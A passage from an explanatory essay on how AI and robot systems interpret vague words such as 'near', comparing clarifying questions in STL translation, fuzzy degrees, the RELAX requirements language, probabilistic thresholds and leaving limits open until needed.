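| DeepSeek-V3 | 32.97% | 38.74% | 51.93% | 50.26% |
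| GPT-4o | 30.82% | 34.86% | 55.24% | 53.71% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 28.72% | 32.57% | 52.83% | 49.76% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35.81% | 40.62% | 56.82% | 53.67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 40.12% | 45.68% | 55.43% | 54.67% |
| KGST, then ClarifySTL | 52.81% | 67.12% | 57.24% | 70.74% |

By these figures, ClarifySTL outperforms KGST by 14.31 points on DeepSTL and 13.50 on STL-DivEn. The paper's abstract gives 13.92 and 12.57 for the same comparison. The discrepancy is small, but it is a reason not to rely on the decimals.

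The last row compares two different systems, so clarification may not account for the whole gain. The general models allow a fairer comparison because each is listed with and without questions. Asking questions raised the accuracy of all five models by about 4 to 6 points on DeepSTL but lowered it by 0.8 to 3.2 points on STL-DivEn. Fang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that interactive methods do better than direct translation. The quality of the questions also matters. When the team replaced ClarifySTL's method of writing questions about vagueness with an ordinary prompt, the average number of rounds on DeepSTL rose from 3.7 to 6.5 and accuracy fell to 62.18 percent.

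The mixed result is less surprising if answers help only when the model writing the specification can use them, as another experiment suggests. *Eliciting Specifications* (Allaham, Vempaty and colleagues, 2026) let a model ask up to three or up to ten questions before a specification was written in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. A simulated developer with the reference solution answered. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 asked the questions and GPT-5.6 wrote the specification, the share of correct specifications rose by 6.3 percentage points to 65.6 percent under the better of the two question limits. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 did both jobs, the share fell under both limits.

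### Who answered, and what they knew

Ten people answered ClarifySTL's questions in the accuracy test, all of them graduate students or researchers with at least three years' experience of STL. Unlike someone who has just bought a vacuum cleaner, they know what a threshold is for and what form the answer should take.

A more basic problem is where the right answer came from. In AmbiEval, GPT-4o had removed the missing number, so a good question is one that would get it back. The accuracy test used requirements that were already vague in the two collections, but the scoring still compared each result with a reference formula that contained a number. Fang and colleagues don't describe what the participants knew about that number. Formulas based on different participants' answers about the same requirement matched in 87.2 percent of pairs. Three people deciding independently what speed is "high"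 would be unlikely to agree so often. The test therefore shows that a system can recover a value that already exists, but it reveals little about users who never had one in mind.

Other recent work on asking for values has the same design:

- *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) scores software agents on whether they ask for deliberately withheld values before acting. Questions too vague to elicit the value count against the agent, as does going ahead with a guess.
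- *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gives agents a tool for questioning the user, and a simulated user replies with the exact text that the researchers removed from the task.
- *Simulating Complex Multi-Turn Tool Calling Interactions in Stateless Execution Environments* (2026) creates dialogues by deleting a value from a request and having the simulated user supply it when asked.

*Interactive Learning from Natural Language and Demonstrations using Signal Temporal Logic* (2022) likewise tested DialogueSTL with a simulated user that knew the correct formula. These tests are sensible for missing information, such as the length of a wait, but for "near" they leave out the most likely reply, that the user doesn't know the threshold.

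### The right number in the wrong place

A system can translate even a definite answer incorrectly. In the ClarifySTL example described earlier, the user asked for a decrease of 0.5 over 30 seconds, but this became a limit on the signal's level, x₂ < 0.5. A signal that falls from 3.0 to 2.0 does what she asked but violates that condition, while one that rises from 0.3 to 0.4 satisfies it.

This mistake is easy to make because a basic STL predicate tests values at a single moment, while measuring a decrease requires comparing values at two moments. A translator would have to define a new signal, such as the value of x₂ now minus its value 30 seconds later, and require the difference to be at least 0.5. Formula accuracy does not reliably catch such mistakes, since "0.5" can be in the right position while the condition around it is wrong.

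Ye and Yin (2026), in *Feedback Makes Perfect*, argue that asking the user before translation can't catch translation errors, because the requirement may be clear and the formula still wrong. Their system translates the formula back into plain language, including any thresholds, and the user accepts or corrects it. In one example, a blind had to stay closed for five minutes, but the first formula required it to be closed only at some moment in that time. The user saw the error in the English version and objected, and the system's second formula was correct.

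Real users tried the system on 40 requirements with each of seven models. They accepted a formula within ten rounds in 202 of the 280 sessions (72.1 percent). Acceptance ranged from 7.5 percent with the smallest model to 100 percent with Qwen3.8-27B, which needed 0.3 corrections per requirement. On a larger set of 500 requirements, with an automated judge in place of the user, accuracy with the strongest models rose from about 89 to 99.2 percent. Experts reviewed 634 accepted formulas and found 629 correct.

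This is good evidence that reading a formula back exposes mistranslations, but weaker evidence about thresholds, because only 43 of the 500 requirements lacked information. A user who reads "x₂ stays below 0.5" can see that this isn't what she said, but she may accept "within 1 metre of the charger" simply because the system proposed it. A developer could measure this by offering some users 0.8 metres and others 1.5 metres. If both groups mostly accept, their acceptance doesn't show where their thresholds lie.

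### Does asking discover a threshold or create one?

*Enabling the Digital Democratic Revival* (2024), a research programme for online democracy, describes elicitation as tracking preferences, mental states that nobody can measure directly. On this view, the user has a threshold for "near" before anyone asks, and a wavering answer is a measurement error.

Many psychologists think instead that people often construct a preference when asked for it. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reviews the evidence. For example, people may choose one option over another and yet give the rejected option a higher numerical rating. They also respond differently to a 90 percent survival rate and the equivalent 10 percent mortality rate. *I Want It That Way* (2023) also describes preferences as built rather than uncovered, and notes that people come to value an option's features more once they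 have chosen it. If "near" works like this, a user who says that 1.14 metres is too far may then keep to that limit because she has said it.

None of this research is about vague words, so applying it to them is an extrapolation. The discovery view seems right for clear cases. Nobody needs to construct an opinion about whether 20 metres is near in a living room, and the user would say "no" to 1.65 metres however the system asked. The creation view is more plausible for the last questions of a bisection, because a user who has to choose between 100 and 101 centimetres has no prior intention to report.

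An experiment could distinguish between the two views. The robot would back away from the charger until the user says it is no longer near, and on another day approach from across the room until she says it is. She might stop it at 1.4 metres on the way out and 1.0 metres on the way in. If she has a fixed threshold, more careful questioning should make the two distances converge. If the questions help to create the threshold, the gap should persist, and each distance may vary less with repetition.

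The two views differ on how a system should revise a threshold when the user gives a new answer. On the discovery view, the new answer is one more measurement, so the system should combine it with the earlier ones and not change the threshold much because of a single remark. On the creation view, the new answer is a new decision and replaces the old one. If the user said 1.0 metre on Monday and 1.4 metres on Thursday, the system should use 1.4 metres, because she didn't choose the average, 1.2, on either day.

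Each view can be right for part of the scale, so a system can treat revisions according to their size. If the user moves the limit from 1.0 to 1.2 metres, both values are reasonable sharpenings of "near", and the system should adopt the new one for that errand without asking her to justify it. If she changes it to 20 metres, she has probably mistyped or wants something other than "near", and the system should check with her before it sends the robot.

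## When is a single fixed threshold the wrong answer?

A system usually ends up storing one number as its limit for "near", whether it guesses the limit, learns it or asks for it. If d is 1 metre, a robot that waits at 0.99 metres obeys the command and one that waits at 1.01 metres disobeys it, though no user would care about the difference. The robustness margin gives the two robots almost the same score (+0.01 and −0.01). But anything that depends on the verdict, such as an alarm or a failed test, is still triggered by the second robot and not the first.

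A single number also discards the speaker's tolerance, because it doesn't record how much a slight miss matters. Suppose a chair blocks every spot within 1 metre of the charger. The planner finds no path that satisfies the formula and may leave the robot in its corner, although the user would have readily accepted 1.2 metres.

The third problem is that a stored number stays fixed when the meaning of a vague word changes with context, and adjusting the number for the comparison class isn't always enough. MacFarlane (2020), in *Indeterminacy as Indecision*, lectures on how people communicate with vague words, takes an example from Delia Graff Fara. Fido is fourteen and Rover is twenty, and each may be "old for a dog", Fido because he is past his healthy years and Rover because hardly any dog lives so long. The standard differs even though the comparison class is the same. Likewise, scaling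 a robot's limit for "near" to the size of the room doesn't account for whether an errand ends in plugging in or only requires a clear doorway.

### Degrees of "near"

Fuzzy logic, which Lotfi Zadeh developed, replaces the yes-or-no test with a degree of membership between 0 and 1. For "near", a designer might choose full membership up to 0.6 metres, none beyond 1.8 metres and a straight line in between. For a distance s between those two points:

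m(s) = (1.8 − s) / 1.2

A robot at 0.99 metres then has a degree of nearness of 0.68, and one at 1.01 metres has 0.66. The degree stops rising at 0.6 metres, so, as with a capped robustness margin, a robot has no reason to go closer.

With fuzzy values, the designer has to justify two numbers and the shape of the line between them. MacFarlane argues that such values make communication harder to explain, because a hearer would have to pick out one of infinitely many assignments of degrees. A user who can't say whether her limit is 1.0 or 1.1 metres certainly can't say whether 1.1 metres is near to degree 0.58 or 0.62.

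Zadeh gets from words to such functions through precisiated natural language, the part of a language that translates into objects a machine can compute with. Nakama, Muñoz and Ruspini explain in *Generalizing Precisiated Natural Language* that each sentence becomes a constraint of the form "X isr R". In "the robot is near the charger", X is the distance, R is the fuzzy set for "near", and r specifies the kind of constraint.

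This form suits descriptions better than actions such as "bring the box to the room", so Nakama and colleagues add sentence patterns built from fixed lists of subjects, verbs, objects and adverbial phrases. A command can also stand for a sequence of simpler ones. Their companion paper, *Generalization and Formalization of Precisiation Language with Applications to Human-Robot Interaction*, for example, breaks "examine patient1 in room1" into finding the patient, checking heart rate and blood pressure, and sending the data.

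In the companion paper's examples, the degree attached to a command measures how feasible it is. One robot has a good camera and no arm, while the other has an arm and a poor camera. The system stores how well each robot performs each action and how well each action works on each object, and takes the smaller value:

| Command | Robot and action | Action and object | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
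| Robot 1, recognise the ball | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Robot 1, hold the pen | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Robot 2, recognise the pen | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Robot 2, hold the ball | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

With ten robots, ten actions and ten objects, 200 stored values yield all 1,000 feasibilities. If the camera breaks, the operator lowers one value, and the feasibilities that depend on it change too. This helps to choose a robot for a job, but it doesn't interpret vague words. Waiting 3 metres from the charger may be perfectly feasible without being near it. The paper's adverbial phrases are also all like "in room1" or "from room1 to room2". The framework allows a designer to add "near" as one of Zadeh's constraints, but the designer would still have to supply the membership function.

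### Requirements that can bend

*RELAX*, a paper from 2009, presents a requirements language for systems that have to adapt while they run. Engineers traditionally write requirements with the word SHALL, which allows no exceptions. RELAX adds operators such as AS EARLY AS POSSIBLE, AS MANY AS POSSIBLE and AS CLOSE AS POSSIBLE TO, and defines them in a temporal logic with fuzzy durations and quantities. The charger command might become:

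The robot SHALL wait AS CLOSE AS POSSIBLE TO 0.6 metres from the charger.

The operator assigns a degree to which the actual distance roughly equals the target. If a chair forces the robot to stop at 0.9 metres, the robot satisfies the requirement to a lower degree rather than failing it outright. The target has to be a sensible distance, because "as close as possible to the charger" would send the robot right up against it.

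*RELAX* also explains why its semantics uses fuzzy degrees instead of probabilities. A probability distribution over arrival times gives the chance that a robot arrives by second 20, but doesn't settle whether second 20 is early enough. A fuzzy degree measures how well an arrival at second 20 meets the requirement, and it falls as the delay grows. For AS EARLY AS POSSIBLE, however, the degree never reaches zero, so a robot told to go to the charger "quickly" would still satisfy the requirement slightly if it arrived the next day.

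The paper's main example is a smart home for Mary, a 65-year-old widow with high blood pressure. Her fridge has to suggest meals with total calories as close as possible to her daily ideal. Her liquid intake should also stay close to an ideal, but she must reach a fixed minimum before bedtime. The rules for the emergency alarm allow no deviation. A charger command could follow the same pattern as the liquid rule: wait as close as possible to 0.6 metres, but always be within reach of the cable before the battery falls to 10 percent.

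The evidence for RELAX is a design exercise in which its developers applied it to an existing description of Mary's home. They report that no industrial partner had yet used it independently and that they had built no analysis tools. They deliberately leave thresholds out so that designers can choose them later. But many adaptive systems switch behaviour when a sensor passes a fixed value, and somebody still has to supply that value.

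### "Near and not near"

The usual fuzzy rules give "and" the smaller of the two degrees and "or" the larger, as robustness does with its values, and "not" gives 1 minus the degree. The membership function above gives "near" a degree of 0.5 at 1.2 metres, so the contradiction "the robot is near and not near" has degree 0.5 there, the same as the harmless repetition "the robot is near and near". The degrees match because the rule for "and" uses only the degrees of the two parts, not how the parts relate.

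The problem also affects comparisons. If robot A is 1.2 metres away and robot B is 1.3, no sharpening of "near" makes B near and A not near, because B is further away. Yet the minimum rule gives "B is near and A isn't" a degree of 0.42. In *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, Kit Fine calls such links between borderline statements penumbral connections, and objects that theories built by extending the ordinary truth tables don't preserve them.

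Defenders of fuzzy logic can reply that "and" doesn't have to mean taking the minimum. The mailing-list post *primer on vagueness* recommends the Łukasiewicz rule, which gives "a and b" the degree max(0, a + b − 1). "Near and not near" then always scores 0, and so does "B is near and A isn't". But "near and near" at 1.2 metres also scores 0. Applying the rule repeatedly is a particular problem for commands that last, since a robot that is near to degree 0.98 in each of 60 recorded seconds would score 0 for the whole minute.

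The minimum also explains some combinations better. MacFarlane discusses Stephen Schiffer's example of a man who is a borderline case of tall, bald, smart and funny. People seem about as undecided about whether he is all four as about each quality separately, as the minimum predicts. Multiplying four independent probabilities of 0.5 would give 0.06, and the Łukasiewicz rule would give 0.

The minimum works well for combining requirements on different scales, such as "near" and "quietly", but poorly when the same word occurs twice. Robot commands rarely contain "near and not near", and a user who says "near, but not too near" means two different limits. This problem matters more for a planner that automatically checks long formulas, where the same word can occur many times.

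### Keeping the whole spread of limits

A probabilistic specification avoids this problem by applying one plausible limit at a time to the whole command, then counting how many of those limits the behaviour satisfies. Suppose users' limits for "near" follow a bell curve with a mean of 1.2 metres and a standard deviation of 0.3 metres. To satisfy 90 percent of users, the robot must stop within 1.2 − 1.28 × 0.3 metres, or about 0.82 metres. Stopping at the average limit of 1.2 metres would satisfy only half of them.

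The right percentage depends on the costs. Let each metre beyond the user's limit cost a, and each metre closer than her limit cost b, because the robot gets in the way. If the robot stops slightly further out, it adds a cost of a for every user whose limit it has already passed and saves b for everyone else. The two effects balance when the share of satisfied users is

a / (a + b)

| Cost of too far : cost of too close | Share of users satisfied | Stopping distance |
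|---|---|---|
| 1 : 3 | 25% | 1.40 m |
| 1 : 1 | 50% | 1.20 m |
| 3 : 1 | 75% | 1.00 m |
| 9 : 1 | 90% | 0.82 m |
| 19 : 1 | 95% | 0.71 m |

The 90 percent figure is right only if being too far is nine times as bad as being too close. If parking too close would block a fire door, the robot should use a much lower percentage. For "don't park near the charger", the robot needs a distance that users would not call near, so it has to stay at least 1.58 metres away to satisfy 90 percent of them.

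How to reduce the remaining dissatisfaction depends on why the limits vary. If they differ from person to person, the robot can learn each user's limit, but a personal setting doesn't help when one user's limit changes from day to day.

Uncertainty about the robot's position is separate from uncertainty about what the word means. *Planning with SiMBA* (2022) treats "the robot is in the region" as true when the probability of being there exceeds a chosen level, but the region has exact edges. One calculation can include both kinds of uncertainty. Adding uncertainty about the robot's distance, with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, moves the stopping distance for 90 percent from 0.82 to about 0.80 metres. A better sensor would hardly help in this case, because most of the uncertainty is about the word's meaning.

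The best robot evidence for keeping several candidates comes from a task without vague words. In *Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)* (Shah, Li and Shah, 2019), a robot arm set a dinner table with eight objects, three of which it had to stack in the right order. From 30 demonstrations, a program had produced 25 possible formulas for the task and given each a probability. The true formula was only the fourth most likely.

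The team compared several ways for the robot to use this list. It could follow the single most likely formula, maximise the total probability of the formulas it satisfied (which the team calls minimum regret), or follow enough of the most likely formulas for their probabilities to add up to a set level, such as 90 percent.

| Method | Formulas used | Violations in 20 runs on the robot | Violations in 20,000 simulated runs |
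|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely formula | 1 | 8 | 10,080 |
| Minimum regret | 25 | 0 | 3 |
| Formulas covering 90% | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| Formulas covering 70% | 3 | 0 | 13 |

The most likely formula lacked one of the ordering rules, so nothing made the robot follow it. Planning with four formulas was nearly as safe as planning with all 25, and it needed 449 states instead of 3,025. Because of its caution, the minimum-regret robot found fewer of the valid ways to set the table.

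Such a list could contain limits for "near", say 0.8, 1.2 and 1.6 metres, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. A robot that follows the most likely limit may stop at 1.2 metres and fail one time in five, while one that minimises regret comes within 0.8 metres. But minimum regret ignores the drawbacks of being too close, so the cost ratio is a better guide for a robot that gets in people's way.

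MacFarlane would object to reading these percentages as the probability that the robot is near. Even if people are 80 percent likely to settle on a limit that includes the robot, he argues, there is no fact about whether it is near until someone decides where the limit is. An engineer can accept this and still use the figure to predict how many users will be content.

### Leaving the limit open until it matters

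The speaker may also have good reason not to settle the limit. In MacFarlane's main example, a chemist tells her assistant that some of the tall test tubes contain hydrofluoric acid. The tubes range from 10 to 25 centimetres, and neither person has decided where "tall" stops. The assistant still understands her. But if she says "clean this test tube" without indicating which one, communication fails. Leaving the boundary of a word like "near" unsettled is often harmless. It is usually a problem when the listener can't tell which object is meant, as with "the charger" in a room with two.

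MacFarlane thinks vague words are useful because they help people plan together. A committee can agree to interview only qualified applicants, and agree that a certain applicant is clearly qualified, long before it agrees on minimum qualifications, and often it never needs to set them. Insisting on exact definitions too early can make agreement harder. Similarly, a household can agree that the robot should spend the night near the charger and that the hallway is too far, without deciding which other spots count as near.

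A robot can do the same by storing a range of admissible limits, say from 0.7 to 1.5 metres, and looking at the free spots when it arrives:

| Free spots | What the robot does | Does the exact limit matter? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m and 2.5 m | waits at 0.5 m | no |
| 2.5 m only | reports that it can't comply | no |
| 1.1 m and 2.5 m | waits at 1.1 m and reports the distance | no, since nothing better is free |
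| 0.5 m in a doorway, 1.1 m out of the way | asks, or weighs the costs | yes |

Only the last case requires a decision about 1.1 metres, and by then the user can see what depends on it. She may find it much easier to answer "in the doorway or a bit further off?" than a question about metres.

The weakness of postponing the decision is that the robot may end up making it alone, without telling anyone. MacFarlane's speakers can challenge each other's use of a word as they talk, but a user can't challenge the robot's choice if the user is asleep or the robot doesn't report it.

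### The case for a sharp line

A fixed threshold has practical advantages over the alternatives. Before the robot moves, a program can check that the planned path stays within 1 metre. An auditor can apply the same number to last year's log and reach the same verdict. A customer and a supplier can write the limit into a contract, whereas a promise to stop "as close as possible" could lead to a dispute about what was possible.

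The alternatives also produce sharp limits, because a robot has to stop somewhere. The membership function above puts the limit at 0.84 metres if the robot must be near to at least degree 0.8, and the 90 percent rule puts it at 0.82 metres. But unlike a system that keeps only "1 metre", one that keeps the spread and the penalties can recalculate the limit when the errand changes.

The complaint about 0.99 and 1.01 metres is also weaker when nobody presents the threshold as the meaning of the word. A rule that robots must stay 2 metres from people sets the threshold far enough out to forbid every borderline case of "too near", without implying that 1.99 metres is dangerous. The rule also forbids some harmless behaviour, but that is usually acceptable when the opposite mistake could injure someone.

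### Which tasks favour which approach

Sharp limits are the best choice for safety rules, acceptance tests and physical constraints such as the length of a cable. Even RELAX, which is designed to loosen requirements, keeps critical ones fixed.

A spread of limits suits a robot that serves many strangers, such as a hotel delivery robot, because surveying people is more practical than asking each guest. The table-setting experiment supports keeping several candidates, but these were rules about order, so it doesn't show that people prefer a robot that stops at the 90 percent distance.

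Fuzzy degrees are most useful when several soft goals compete and the system has to give up a little of each, as with Mary's calories and her electricity use. The evidence for this is a worked design, with no measurements of whether Mary would be better off.

Leaving the limit open works for everyday errands when the user is nearby and a poor choice is easy to correct. But one of the requirements in Mary's home is an alarm that must sound if she has shown no activity for a number of hours "to be determined". The designers could leave the number blank while they discussed the system, but they have to fill it in before she moves in, because she may be unable to answer a question when the alarm is needed.
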